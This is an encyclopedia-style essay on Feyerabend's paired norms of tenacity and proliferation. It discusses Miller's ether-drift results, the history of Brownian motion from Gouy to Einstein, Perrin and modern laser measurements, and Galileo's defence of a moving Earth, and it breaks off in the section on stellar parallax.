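# Tenacity and proliferation: when scientists should keep a troubled theory and when they should invent rivals

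## What the two principles say and why Feyerabend paired them

Tenacity and proliferation are two norms for scientific research that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) defended as a pair. Tenacity means keeping and developing a promising theory even though some evidence counts against it. Proliferation means inventing rivals to a theory even when it seems sound. Both address the old question in the philosophy of science of when it is reasonable to give up a theory. On their own, the norms have opposing effects, since tenacity protects established ideas and proliferation adds competitors, but Feyerabend thought each needs the other. Critics have asked whether the pair forbids anything, and how a scientist who follows it differs from a dogmatist.

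In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Feyerabend described tenacity as the advice to select, from the available theories, the one that promises the most fruitful results, and to stay with it "even if the actual difficulties it encounters are considerable". He described proliferation as a readiness to introduce and work out alternatives, even when the popular view looks "fully justified and without blemish". Reviving an old theory also counts as proliferation, as Oliveira points out in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend's Pluralism* (2021).

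Feyerabend used the word "principle" for both norms "for mnemonic reasons only", and he called the argument that joins them a methodological fairytale. He later doubted, in *Against Method*, that anyone can fruitfully discuss principles apart from the concrete research they bear on. On that view, the two norms must be judged case by case.

### Why one result seldom refutes a theory

Both norms took shape in a long argument with falsificationism, the view of Feyerabend's teacher Karl Popper. Popper started from the logical point that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. He concluded that scientists should propose bold, testable theories, try hard to refute them, and treat any that survive as only not yet refuted. A naive falsificationist goes further and rejects a theory at its first failed test.

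The trouble is that a theory on its own predicts very little. To derive an observable result O from a theory T, a scientist must add auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, which are further claims about instruments, background conditions or other sciences. The prediction then has the form

(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O does not occur, logic shows only that at least one item on the left is false, not which one. The false item may be T, or it may be the assumption that the thermometer works. A result that conflicts, or seems to conflict, with what a theory implies is called an anomaly.

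Feyerabend's example is the claim that the Earth moves round the Sun. An astronomer who tests it needs assumptions about the Earth's atmosphere and about how motion affects moving bodies, which serve as premises in the derivation. The astronomer also needs assumptions about the senses and the telescope, and Feyerabend gave these a deeper role because they determine which impressions to trust and supply the concepts for reporting them. Philosophers call observations that depend on theory in this way theory-laden. *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) had made a similar point with a voltmeter. Someone who understands only how the needle moves and what happens inside the instrument cannot infer that it indicates voltage.

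These parts of science need not improve at the same pace. Feyerabend saw no reason to expect the invention of the telescope to bring the right physiological optics at once. Basic theories and their auxiliary sciences are often "out of phase", so a new theory may face contrary results only because it does not yet fit the rest of science. He also urged patience because theories can improve until they explain results that at first counted against them. And because experimenters make different errors, perfect agreement between a theory and all the available evidence would be suspicious even if the theory were true.

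These considerations permit scientists to keep a theory but don't give them a reason to keep it. The philosopher Larry Laudan took this distinction from Pierre Duhem, the French physicist after whom philosophers name the problem of auxiliary assumptions. Even if it is always logically possible to save T by blaming something else, doing so may be unreasonable. It would be natural to ask T's defenders what they blame instead and why. Feyerabend asked for less. He wanted methods for keeping a theory "even if testable explanations for the clash are not immediately forthcoming".

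### Miller's ether drift

His example of a slow explanation comes from the work of the American physicist Dayton C. Miller. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Their interferometer split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular arms and recombined them to form a pattern of fringes. If the Earth moved through the ether, the pattern should have shifted as the apparatus turned, but the shift they saw was far too small. Lord Kelvin then urged Morley and Miller to build a better instrument. According to *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), a paper that favours a minority reading of the data, they lengthened the light path to 32 metres. Their 1905 result was near zero, but they had combined morning and evening readings in a way that Miller later thought mistaken.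 Each set alone indicated a speed of about 7.5 kilometres per second. Miller went on measuring at Mount Wilson in California, and in 1933 he announced that he had determined the absolute motion of the Earth. Special relativity, by then the accepted theory, holds that there is no absolute motion.

The editors of the Einstein Papers report that Einstein early on attributed Miller's results to small temperature differences in the interferometer. Miller (1926) agreed, in a letter to him, that a difference of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light path would displace the fringes by the amount observed. This did not show that a temperature difference had actually caused the displacement. Feyerabend estimated that physicists needed about twenty-five years to reach a satisfactory account, and he noted that the Dutch physicist H. A. Lorentz had given up in despair long before.

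Even twenty-five years looks too short. In *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result* (2006), Roberts went back to the raw data because he found the 1955 re-examination by Robert Shankland and colleagues incomplete. It showed a loose correlation between signal and temperature drift but did not explain how the drift could produce so regular a signal. In the run Roberts examined most closely, the pattern drifted by about six fringes, while the supposed signal measured about 0.06 of a fringe. Miller subtracted the drift as though it followed a straight line, which it did not, and averaged over many turns of the apparatus. This procedure turns slow noise into a smooth wave with two cycles per turn, the pattern Miller expected from the ether. The error bars, which Miller never drew, come to 0.7 or 0.8 of a fringe on each point, more than ten times the size of the signal.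 Roberts relied on signal-processing methods that physicists developed after Miller's death, so for decades the experiment lacked the auxiliary science needed to interpret it.

The physicists who kept relativity were right to do so, but the episode supports tenacity less than Feyerabend's footnote suggests. Many related experiments had found no drift, so these physicists were weighing Miller's results against a larger body of evidence. They also suspected a specific cause for his results, which meets the stricter demand as well as Feyerabend's looser one. Roberts complains that people on both sides had judged Miller's claim mainly by whether it suited their prejudices, and keeping a theory for that reason would protect a false one just as well.

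### From tenacity to rivals

Feyerabend asked Thomas Kuhn how scientists could ever have a reason to leave a theory if they are allowed to keep it despite contrary facts. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher, held that most research is normal science, which means solving puzzles within a framework that nobody questions. Scientists might drop a framework out of frustration or boredom, or its defenders might die out, as Max Planck remarked, but none of these is an argument against the framework. Feyerabend's own answer is as follows.

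1. Theories can improve, and the auxiliary assumptions behind any test can be wrong. Scientists may therefore keep a theory T in the face of contrary results, however plain.
2. Whoever accepts this can no longer treat contrary results, taken alone, as sufficient grounds for removing T.
3. A rival theory T′ can supply what the results lack. It can make the difficulties of T more conspicuous and at the same time promise a way to solve them.
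4. Tenacity includes the advice to choose the theory that promises most. Once T′ promises more than T, that advice favours T′.
5. Scientists who want to be able to replace their basic theories by rational means must therefore let rivals arise and develop, which is proliferation.

In the fourth step, Feyerabend says that the removal of T "is urged by the principle of tenacity itself". Tenacity can support this change because he defined it to include selecting a theory, and not only keeping the one scientists already have.

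A rival can make an odd result count more heavily against a theory T, as a simple probability example illustrates, although Feyerabend did not argue in these terms. Suppose that physicists give T a probability of 80 percent, and that the result has a 5 percent chance of occurring if T is true, because an auxiliary assumption would have to fail. Without a worked-out rival, they have no particular reason to expect the result if T is false either, so suppose that chance is also 5 percent. The result then leaves the probability of T at 80 percent. Now suppose that someone develops a rival that has the remaining 20 percent probability and gives the result a 50 percent chance. The odds on T were 4 to 1, and the same result now multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, which lowers the probability of T to about 29 percent.

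The argument has gaps as a proof. It doesn't establish when scientists should start developing rivals, so they could wait until a theory is in serious trouble. Feyerabend drew on Kuhn's own history to reply that if anomalies exist throughout a framework's life, scientists have no reason to wait. He also argued that scientists can recognise some anomalies of a theory only with the help of a rival, a thesis called anomaly importation. His chief example was Brownian motion. The word "promises" is a more serious problem, because Feyerabend gave no measure of promise and a scientist attached to T can always rate its prospects a little higher. Rivals are also not the only remedy. Experimenters can test auxiliary assumptions directly, for instance by controlling the temperature of an interferometer. If one assumption after another passes, T is in difficulty even without a rival.

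Feyerabend's norm is stronger than the rule of tenacity that Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher, proposed in 1963, under which scientists keep a theory unless it becomes inconsistent with the data. A scientist can follow Putnam's rule with only one theory, and Putnam in fact wanted the number of theories always reduced to one or zero. Feyerabend wanted scientists to keep a theory even when data contradict it, and he suggested that the problems this creates can be solved only if several incompatible theories are available at every stage. Neither rule is related to the "method of tenacity" described by Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who meant the habit of clinging to a belief and avoiding whatever might unsettle it.

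### How Feyerabend arrived at the pair

Feyerabend arrived at proliferation before tenacity. He credited Popper's lectures, which he attended in 1948 and 1952, with the point that refuting a theory takes at least one other theory, though Popper allowed that the other theory might be unstated background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Feyerabend* also cites the influence of the physicist David Bohm, a friend from 1957 onwards and the author of an unorthodox version of quantum theory. In 1961 Feyerabend read the manuscript of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and answered it in four long letters. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, quotes Feyerabend's claim in these letters that scientists need alternatives because they cannot find the anomalies in the current theory without them.

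The 1962 essay turned this into a proposal about testing. Feyerabend argued that the proper unit for a test is a set of theories that partly overlap, agree with the known facts and contradict one another. He also recommended such sets as "a most potent antidote against dogmatism", since dogmatism comes partly from an inability to imagine alternatives. Tenacity is absent from the essay, where he argued the opposite, that scientists should abandon a theory as soon as a test does not produce the predicted result. He expanded the case for variety in papers of 1963 and 1965, where, as Bschir shows, he tied it to a humanitarian outlook and to democracy.

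In Feyerabend's 1962 account, rival theories provided additional tests for people who would drop a refuted theory at once. In the 1970 essay, their role was to give people who keep refuted theories a way to change their minds. Feyerabend credited Kuhn with discovering the function of tenacity. He credited Imre Lakatos, who applied tenacity to research programmes and not to single theories, with the insight that tenacity and proliferation are always present together rather than alternating. Feyerabend had read an early version of the essay in Popper's seminar in March 1967, nine months before the letters in which he broke with Popper's school. The last part of the printed text reflects the break. There Feyerabend turns against the "Popperian" position of the earlier sections and argues that science is, and should be, less rational than that position allows.

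Feyerabend did not claim that either norm was especially new. He found the idea that knowledge grows through a struggle between alternative views in the Presocratics, as Popper had, and in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The physicists Ernst Mach and Ludwig Boltzmann, influenced mainly by Darwinism, had applied it to science. Feyerabend cited dialectical materialists who disliked "idealistic" flights of fancy as precedents for tenacity, and Engels, Lenin and Trotsky as precedents for combining the two norms. Oliveira thinks the debt to Darwin goes deeper and compares proliferation with Darwin's principle of divergence, by which more varied descendants can occupy more places in nature. The comparison explains why Feyerabend preferred radically different rivals to small variations on the accepted theory, but it is an analogy and not evidence about research.

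### A norm for one scientist or for a field

One person can follow the principle of tenacity as worded, by choosing a theory and staying with it. Proliferation is harder to follow alone, since few people can develop several incompatible theories at once. Feyerabend was describing a community when he spoke of science at work as "the active interplay of various tenaciously held views". Bschir likewise reads his early pluralism as a rejection of monism, meaning a scientific community's shared commitment to a single paradigm, or guiding framework. A field can satisfy both norms even if none of its members does. Most go on solving puzzles within the accepted theory while a few build rivals, and Feyerabend thought one person could be enough to revolutionise an epoch.

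The two readings can lead to different judgments of the same stubborn researcher. If tenacity is a norm for the field, colleagues can tolerate someone who overrates a failing theory, because others will supply the criticism. If it is a norm for the individual, the researcher has to do more, because Feyerabend expected people to use criticism to develop their views, and he counted comparison with existing alternatives as part of that criticism.

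The individual reading also makes the two norms conflict. If all scientists agreed on which theory was most promising and worked on that one, nobody would be left to build a rival. Proliferation therefore depends on scientists who disagree about what is promising, or on institutions willing to pay a few of them to work against the majority's judgement.

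## Brownian motion: can a rival theory be the only way to see a refutation?

Feyerabend used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, as his main evidence that a field loses something when everyone works on the same theory. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, reports that the philosopher John Preston counted eleven times that Feyerabend used the example, though Feyerabend never gave its history in detail. Feyerabend had found it in a book by Bohm and used it to support a thesis that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene later named "anomaly importation" because the anomaly enters the old theory from a competitor.

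### Motion without an outside cause

The botanist Robert Brown made the first systematic observations of Brownian motion in 1827 and published them the next year. He watched particles from pollen, about five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, move in water. He showed that they were not alive, and powdered wood and nickel moved in the same way. Smaller particles moved faster, and none came to rest.

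Most physicists ignored the discovery for decades. The French physicist Jean Perrin supposed that those who had heard of it blamed weak currents, like those that move dust in a sunbeam. Perrin (1910) recounted in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* that a few writers instead suspected molecules of causing the motion. In the late 1870s two priests, Delsaulx and Carbonnelle, published notes on this idea, and Carbonnelle explained why a particle's size should matter. Molecules strike a large surface so often that their pushes even out, but on a very small surface they don't, so the net push keeps changing in strength and direction.

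In 1888 Louis Georges Gouy tried to rule out every outside cause of Brownian motion. To test for vibration, he compared the motion at night in the countryside with the motion by day near a busy street. He let his liquids reach an even temperature, which should have stopped any convection currents. He also cut the light a thousandfold and changed its colour. None of this made an appreciable difference. Neighbouring particles also moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them together.

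Gouy saw that this threatened the second law of thermodynamics. In its strict form, the law forbids any process whose only result is to take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it into work. A machine that did this, called a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, could drive a ship with heat drawn from the sea without creating any energy. A particle denser than water sometimes rises, which takes work against gravity. If no outside source supplies the energy, it must come from the heat of the water, which was initially at a uniform temperature. This conserves energy, because the water near a particle cools slightly when the particle speeds up, but it violates the strict second law.

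Physicists who believed in molecules could accept this. In the kinetic theory, heat is the irregular motion of molecules, and for large bodies the second law is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Their opponents, the energeticists, treated thermodynamics as exact and regarded atoms as an untestable hypothesis. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was the best known of them. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, Gouy did not convince this group, and the most widely accepted explanation was still Sigmund Exner's, that heat or light caused the motion by setting up small currents in the liquid. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré presented Gouy's results in a 1904 lecture and concluded that the principles of thermodynamics might yet survive unchanged.

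### Einstein's formula

Einstein started from the kinetic theory and looked for observable consequences. He had so little data on Brownian motion that he could not tell whether it was the movement he was predicting. In *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, Einstein (1905) explained in advance what each result would mean. If the movement existed and followed his laws, classical thermodynamics would not apply exactly even to regions large enough to see in a microscope. If the prediction failed, that would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory.

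1. In the kinetic theory, a suspended particle differs from a dissolved molecule only in size. Suspended particles must therefore exert osmotic pressure, the pressure of dissolved molecules on a membrane that they cannot cross. Classical thermodynamics, as physicists usually interpreted it, gave no reason to expect this pressure.
2. Suppose a steady force pushes the particles through the liquid. A sphere of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η then moves at a speed equal to the force divided by 6πηa. Particles accumulate on one side until diffusion carries back as many as the force brings. Setting the two flows equal gives the diffusion coefficient, D = kT/(6πηa). Here T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which equals the gas constant divided by Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules in a gram-molecule.
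3. If a particle's successive displacements are independent of each other, the average of the squared displacement along one direction grows in proportion to time: ⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt.

Einstein worked out an example for a sphere one micrometre across in water at 17 °C, taking N as 6 × 10²³ from the kinetic theory of gases and the viscosity as 0.00135 pascal-seconds. In modern units this gives

D = (1.39 × 10⁻²³ × 290) / (6π × 0.00135 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ m²/s,

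or 0.32 square micrometres per second. The typical displacement in one second is √(2 × 0.32), about 0.8 micrometres. In a minute the particle gets only √60 times as far, about 6 micrometres, because it keeps doubling back.

The square root also explains an earlier failure. In 1900 F. M. Exner measured the speeds of particles in water and found them almost a thousand times smaller than the kinetic theory seemed to require (Li and Raizen 2012, *Brownian motion at short time scales*). Under the theory's equipartition theorem, all particles at a given temperature have the same average kinetic energy, whatever their size. A silica sphere one micrometre across should then have a typical speed of about 2 millimetres per second along any one direction. But in water it loses its velocity in about a tenth of a microsecond and moves off in a new direction.

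Anyone who divides the distance between two sightings by the time between them therefore gets a speed of √(2D/t), which depends on how long they waited. With Einstein's values, the speed is 0.8 micrometres per second for sightings one second apart and 8 for sightings a hundredth of a second apart. An interval of about a sixth of a second would produce an error as large as Exner's. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg also tried to estimate molecular velocities from those observed for particles. According to an editorial note in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein wrote a paper in 1907 mainly to correct misunderstandings in Svedberg's work.

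Before 1905, the kinetic theory also had an anomaly. Sirtes and Oberheim count Exner's work among the attempts to show that the theory could not explain Brownian motion. Its supporters needed tenacity to keep it until Einstein identified displacement as the quantity to measure. In 1906, the Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski independently reached the same law, apart from a numerical factor.

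### Perrin's count of grains

Perrin's experiments from 1908 onwards confirmed the displacement law with a precision that Einstein had not thought possible. But Perrin derived his 1910 values for Avogadro's number from another consequence of the kinetic theory. If suspended grains behave like the molecules of a gas, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does. Perrin made grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, with a radius of 0.212 micrometres, and counted 13,000 of them at four levels 30 micrometres apart. Their concentrations from the lowest level upwards were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the concentration fell by the same fraction at each step, the proportions would be 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

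The rate of thinning and the size and density of the grains give N. Five series of experiments gave a rough average of 69 × 10²², and the most careful of them gave 70 × 10²². Perrin adopted the value from a sixth series, 70.5 × 10²². This is about 17 percent above the modern value of 60.2 × 10²², but he reckoned that estimates from the compressibility of gases could be wrong by perhaps 40 percent.

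*Einstein on Brownian Motion*, an editorial essay in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, credits the laws of Brownian motion and their verification with helping to persuade the many physicists who still doubted that atoms were real. Even Ostwald accepted that classical thermodynamics had limits. Later textbooks kept the theory but restricted it to systems large enough that fluctuations don't matter.

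### Feyerabend's schema

Feyerabend turned this history into a general pattern. Merritt (2021), in *Feyerabend's rule and dark matter*, a paper that applies the pattern to present-day cosmology, quotes a version from 1964. In outline, with T now standing for a theory again:

1. Theory T implies F.
2. In fact F′ holds, and F′ is incompatible with F.
3. The laws of nature rule out any instrument that could distinguish F from F′.
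4. A rival T′ implies F′, covers the facts that support T, and makes further predictions A.
5. Tests confirm A.
6. The success of A indirectly shows that F′ holds, and so indirectly refutes T.

For Brownian motion, T is classical thermodynamics with its strict second law. F is the claim that the water's heat does not keep the particle moving, and F′ is the claim that it does. A includes Einstein's displacement law.

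Feyerabend defended step 3 by describing what a direct test would require. Experimenters would have to follow the particle's exact path to find the changes in its kinetic energy and the work it did against the resistance of the water. They would also have to measure heat accurately enough to show that the water had lost exactly that amount. Feyerabend thought this impossible because the instruments would interfere with the system. A rough calculation, which is not his, indicates how difficult the heat measurement would be. The particle's average kinetic energy is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Losing that much heat would cool a cubic micrometre of water by little more than a billionth of a degree, while the kinetic theory implies that the temperature of that volume already fluctuates by about half a thousandth of a degree.

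But those fluctuations are part of T′, so an energeticist would have had no reason to think the measurement was physically impossible and could have kept waiting for a better thermometer. This supports Feyerabend's case, since people who knew only T would not even have understood why their direct tests kept failing.

Step 6 is weaker than Feyerabend's phrase "indirect proof" suggests. A false theory can make true predictions, so the success of A supports T′ without proving it. Merritt discusses a more modest reading, which he finds in the work of the philosopher Ronald Laymon. On this reading, confirmed predictions support T′ and, because T′ contradicts T, count equally against T. Merritt adds that T must already look troubled on its own terms. Feyerabend called such trouble "open" because a harmless explanation might still turn up. A successful rival makes it harder to wait for that explanation,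 because the rival already explains T's failure.

### Did Gouy need atoms?

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, accepted that observation alone did not determine the right description of Brownian motion, and that scientists had to justify a description that brought it into conflict with the second law. But he argued that they could do this without an alternative theory, and that nobody at the time had thought they needed one. His evidence was Gouy's work.

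Perrin's account of 1910 supports Laymon. Perrin derived the conflict from two premises, that energy is conserved and that Gouy had eliminated the outside sources. If both are true, the energy of a rising particle can only have come from the heat of the water, so nobody needs to measure that heat. Step 3 of the schema may therefore be true but not matter much, because experimenters who cannot tell F from F′ with an instrument may be able to do so by elimination.

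Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that the second law could not have been refuted until physicists had confirmed the remarkable predictions of some rival theory. Physicists could rule out only the causes that someone had thought of, and the motion might have come from an unknown source of energy. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy drew his conclusion before the discovery of X-rays in 1895.

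This reply sets a standard that Perrin could not meet either, because counting grains does not exclude an unknown source of energy. Even a rival theory cannot provide a certain refutation. If a refutation needs only good reasons, Gouy had some, but Einstein and Perrin added a great deal to them. An unknown source of energy might have kept the particles moving, but it would have been a strange coincidence if it moved them by the amount Einstein had calculated from temperature, viscosity and particle size, with a value of N taken from the study of gases.

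Sirtes and Oberheim also defend Feyerabend by arguing that only a committed atomist, as Gouy was, could have concluded that the motion refuted the law. Laymon had admitted that Gouy used models like Maxwell's, but pointed out that the concept of an atom did not appear in Gouy's arguments. Sirtes and Oberheim reply that a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, includes laws, values and model solutions as well as concepts. They cite as evidence that sixty years passed between Brown's publication and Gouy's, and that the conclusion became plausible only after Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory of gases.

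The sixty years are misleading, because Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated the second law only around 1850, and before that Brownian motion had no such law to violate. Gouy's atomism doesn't settle whether his argument depended on it either. His beliefs may explain why he did the experiments, but someone who doubted atoms could have checked each of his premises. The energeticists were treating the motion as a problem well before 1905. Sirtes and Oberheim grant that Gouy's work forced the energeticists to recognise a potential refutation, and the historian Mary Jo Nye, whom they cite, lists dozens of experiments and several theories that tried to reconcile the motion with classical principles.

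The history can't completely settle whether a rival theory was needed to see the refutation, because the kinetic theory was already available when Gouy published, so nobody had to judge his results without a rival.

### Two objections to the schema

Laudan pointed out in 1989 that nothing in the schema prevents T from also implying A, in which case the success of A cannot count against T. Merritt answers with a principle from the philosopher John Worrall: when one theory predicts a fact directly and its competitor accounts for it only by adjusting parameters afterwards, the fact supports only the first.

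The answer helps when T can be adjusted to fit A, but not when T implies A outright, so Feyerabend must also require that T would not have led scientists to expect A. Einstein's prediction meets this condition because classical thermodynamics gave no reason to expect osmotic pressure from suspended particles, the first step of the derivation, and had no term for N, the number of molecules.

Worrall's own complaint, from 1991, was about a version of the schema that Feyerabend published in 1965, in which F′ "triggers, or causes" an easily observed process. Worrall found "triggers" obscure and took it to mean that F′ causes the process through natural laws. Feyerabend replied that Worrall could look the word up in any dictionary. Merritt proposes a more useful reading, in which the predictions of T′ bear most strongly on the refutation when they follow from the same assumptions as F′ does. The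 displacement law meets this condition because it depends on the same molecular agitation that turns the water's heat into motion.

Worrall's causal reading also exposes a tension in the 1965 version. If F′ produces a visible process and F does not, anyone who sees the process has distinguished F′ from F, so the two were not experimentally indistinguishable. Feyerabend can avoid this only by saying that observers could see the process but not its connection with F′. This describes Brownian motion better. Thousands of people could have watched the particles move, but they had no reason to think that the motion came from heat.

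### The measurement Einstein thought impossible

In his 1907 paper Einstein concluded that nobody could observe the true velocity of a Brownian particle, at least an ultramicroscopic one, because the velocity changes too quickly. Mark Raizen's group at the University of Texas has since measured it for larger particles. The group held glass beads in air with focused laser beams (Li, Kheifets and colleagues, *Measurement of the Instantaneous Velocity of a Brownian Particle*, 2010). Air offers less resistance than water, so a bead three micrometres across keeps its velocity for about 48 microseconds at close to atmospheric pressure. A moving bead deflects the laser light slightly, which let the physicists calculate a velocity every 5 microseconds. The results were very close to the predicted typical speed of 0.429 millimetres per second, with measurement noise of about 4.8 percent of that speed,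 according to *Optomechanics of Levitated Dielectric Particles* (2013).

Velocity was harder to measure in liquids. Raizen and Li (2015), in *The measurement Einstein deemed impossible*, concede the objection that Einstein was talking about liquids. Kheifets and colleagues (2014), in *Observation of Brownian Motion in Liquids at Short Times*, had already measured the velocity in a liquid by replacing water with acetone, which is less viscous, and using a denser bead of barium titanate glass. They found a typical speed of 0.174 millimetres per second against a prediction of 0.180, after allowing for the liquid that the bead pushes along. The velocity of a silica bead in water still changed too fast to measure accurately. Boynewicz, Thumann and Raizen (2026), in *Observation of super-ballistic Brownian motion in liquid*, report that the standard picture of the motion at short times is true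 only on average.

These experiments remove part of Feyerabend's argument. He had listed the particle's exact motion among the things that physical law makes impossible to measure, but for some particles only the technology of the time prevented the measurement. A physicist who rejected atoms could also have calculated how fast the instruments had to be, because how long a particle keeps its velocity depends on its mass and on friction.

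The other part of the argument still stands, because the Texas group did not measure the heat that the surrounding fluid lost. Their method also would not have satisfied a determined energeticist, because a laser beam is an outside source of energy, the kind Gouy took care to exclude. The experiments confirm the equipartition theorem in a new way, but they are not the direct refutation of the second law that Feyerabend said was impossible.

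### What survives of the thesis

*Feyerabend's Theoretical Pluralism* (2021) mentions that rival theories can draw attention to facts nobody had noticed, and that some facts are undetectable without a rival. Neither claim quite fits Brownian motion, which people had known about for decades before anyone saw what it implied. For a known phenomenon, the strong thesis is that scientists need a rival to recognise it as a refutation. The weak thesis is that a rival makes a known anomaly stronger evidence against the theory.

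The weak thesis survives. In 1888 the endless motion convinced mainly those who already believed in molecules. By about 1913 the same motion had persuaded both camps, because a rival theory had been worked out and its numerical predictions confirmed. The probability example in the previous section would lead us to expect roughly this. Even Kuhn could accept this much, since he acknowledged that one theory can create problems for another. For example, Lord Kelvin's estimate of how long the Earth had taken to cool led Darwin to revise his theory.

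The strong thesis fails as a claim about what is possible in principle. Gouy's elimination of outside causes was another route to the same conclusion, though a less persuasive one, and better instruments have since made part of a third route possible. The thesis is easier to defend if it is limited to the period. With the knowledge and equipment of 1900, an energeticist could reasonably keep looking for a hidden current or an unknown source of energy, and no experiment then available would have settled the matter unless researchers used the kinetic theory to decide what to measure.

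The weak thesis gives scientists a reason to develop rivals once they know of an anomaly, but Feyerabend wanted them to start while the accepted theory still looked sound. To support this, he needs cases in which the rival came first and led scientists to evidence they would otherwise have missed. Einstein's paper is a partial example, because he derived the motion from the kinetic theory and left open whether it was the motion Brown had described. Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics is a stronger example, because work on an unorthodox theory led to an entirely new experiment.

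### How far Popper could agree

Feyerabend presented the thesis as an attack on an assumption he called the autonomy principle, that the facts relevant to testing a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives. Bschir argues that Popper was not his target, and Tambolo (2015), in *A tale of three theories*, finds his argument persuasive. Feyerabend hardly ever attributed to Popper the view that scientists test a single theory against given facts, and Popper did not hold it. Bschir sees proliferation as an extension of ideas already in Popper's *Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

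Popper held that a few stray observations do not refute a theory. Scientists must first accept a "falsifying hypothesis", a low-level hypothesis that describes a reproducible effect and contradicts the theory. So they can refute one theory only by accepting another, however modest. Preston observed that Feyerabend saw no reason to stop at modest hypotheses and thought that comprehensive theories provided the most severe tests.

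Brownian motion fits both versions. Gouy's result amounts to a low-level hypothesis that small particles in a liquid at a uniform temperature keep moving without an outside supply of energy. Popper's rules would have let physicists reject the strict second law as soon as they accepted this hypothesis. Most did not accept it until a comprehensive theory, the kinetic theory, explained the motion and predicted how far the particles would go. A follower of Popper can regard this as a fact about how scientists come to accept a falsifying hypothesis, and can welcome the kinetic theory's help.

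Popper and Feyerabend disagree about what a rival theory adds. For Popper, the empirical content of a theory consists of the observable events it forbids, and this does not depend on which other theories exist. The second law forbade the conversion of heat into work at a single temperature before anyone connected the law with Brown's particles. Feyerabend held that alternatives increase the content and testability of the accepted theory, and concluded that empiricists have a duty to invent them. Popper never recommended multiplying rivals for that purpose. Feyerabend also came to think that scientists should keep using refuted theories to criticize their successors, and he cited atomism as an old idea that had been revived and used to overthrow a modern one.

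## Galileo's defence of a moving Earth and the charge of "anything goes"

Feyerabend's favourite example of tenacity was Galileo Galilei. In 1632 Galileo defended Nicolaus Copernicus's claim that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year, although much of the evidence then seemed to count against it. Feyerabend thought that Galileo was right to persist, and that he succeeded only by breaking rules that philosophers of science recommend. Critics concluded that Feyerabend had left science with no rules, and summed up his view in his own phrase, "anything goes".

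### The stone and the tower

Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* takes up an old argument against a spinning Earth. A stone dropped from the top of a tower lands at its foot. If the Earth turned, the argument goes, the tower would move east while the stone fell, and the stone would land far to the west. At the latitude of Florence the ground would move at about 335 metres per second, and a stone takes a little over three seconds to fall 50 metres, so it should land about a kilometre from the tower.

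Galileo's opponents needed two auxiliary assumptions to reach this prediction. The first, about dynamics (the science of motion), was that a stone stops sharing the tower's sideways motion as soon as someone drops it. The second was that a stone that appears to fall straight down really does. Feyerabend called such assumptions "natural interpretations", because people make them so readily that they mistake them for part of what they see.

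Galileo kept the spinning Earth and replaced both assumptions. In his dynamics, the stone keeps the sideways motion it had at the top, so it travels east as fast as the tower does. In his account of perception, people notice only motion they do not share, so an observer moving east with the tower and the stone sees only the fall. Ships made this plausible, because in a cabin below deck, drops from a hanging bottle fall into the jar beneath it whether the ship is at anchor or sailing smoothly. On these assumptions, the stone lands at the foot of the tower whether or not the Earth turns, so the observation no longer counts against Copernicus.

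Feyerabend stressed how little independent support the new assumptions had. In his telling, Galileo introduced his law of motion ad hoc, to protect Copernicus's theory, and then persuaded readers that they had believed it all along. One character in the *Dialogue* is certain that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land at the foot of the mast, though he has not tried it. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi carried out the experiment on a galley at Marseille in 1640, and the stone landed at the foot of the mast, as Galileo had predicted.

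Better dynamics eventually turned the tower experiment, which had seemed to prove that the Earth was at rest, into evidence that it turns. The top of a tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the foot, so it moves east slightly faster, and a falling stone should land slightly to the east. For a 50-metre tower at Florence, the deflection is about 6 millimetres. In 1831 the German physicist Ferdinand Reich dropped balls down a mine shaft about 158 metres deep and found an average deflection of about 28 millimetres, close to the predicted value.

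### Mars, the telescope and the missing parallax

Feyerabend defended tenacity mainly because the sciences needed to test a new theory often lag behind it. The lagging science was dynamics in the case of the tower and optics in the case of Mars. Galileo reckoned that, if the Copernican system was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large when nearest the Earth as when farthest away, but it looked only four or five times as large to the naked eye. His telescope showed the expected change. But when he began observing in 1609, nobody had an adequate theory of how the telescope worked, and some people who tried it at Bologna in 1610 saw single stars as double. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo was using one doubtful idea to support another.

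The stars were a harder problem for Copernicans. If the Earth circles the Sun, a nearby star should seem to shift against more distant ones over the year, as a tree seems to shift against the hills when a traveller walks past it. Astronomers call half of the total shift the star's parallax. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe could measure positions to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, and found no parallax. Copernicans had to reply that the stars were too far away for him to detect it.

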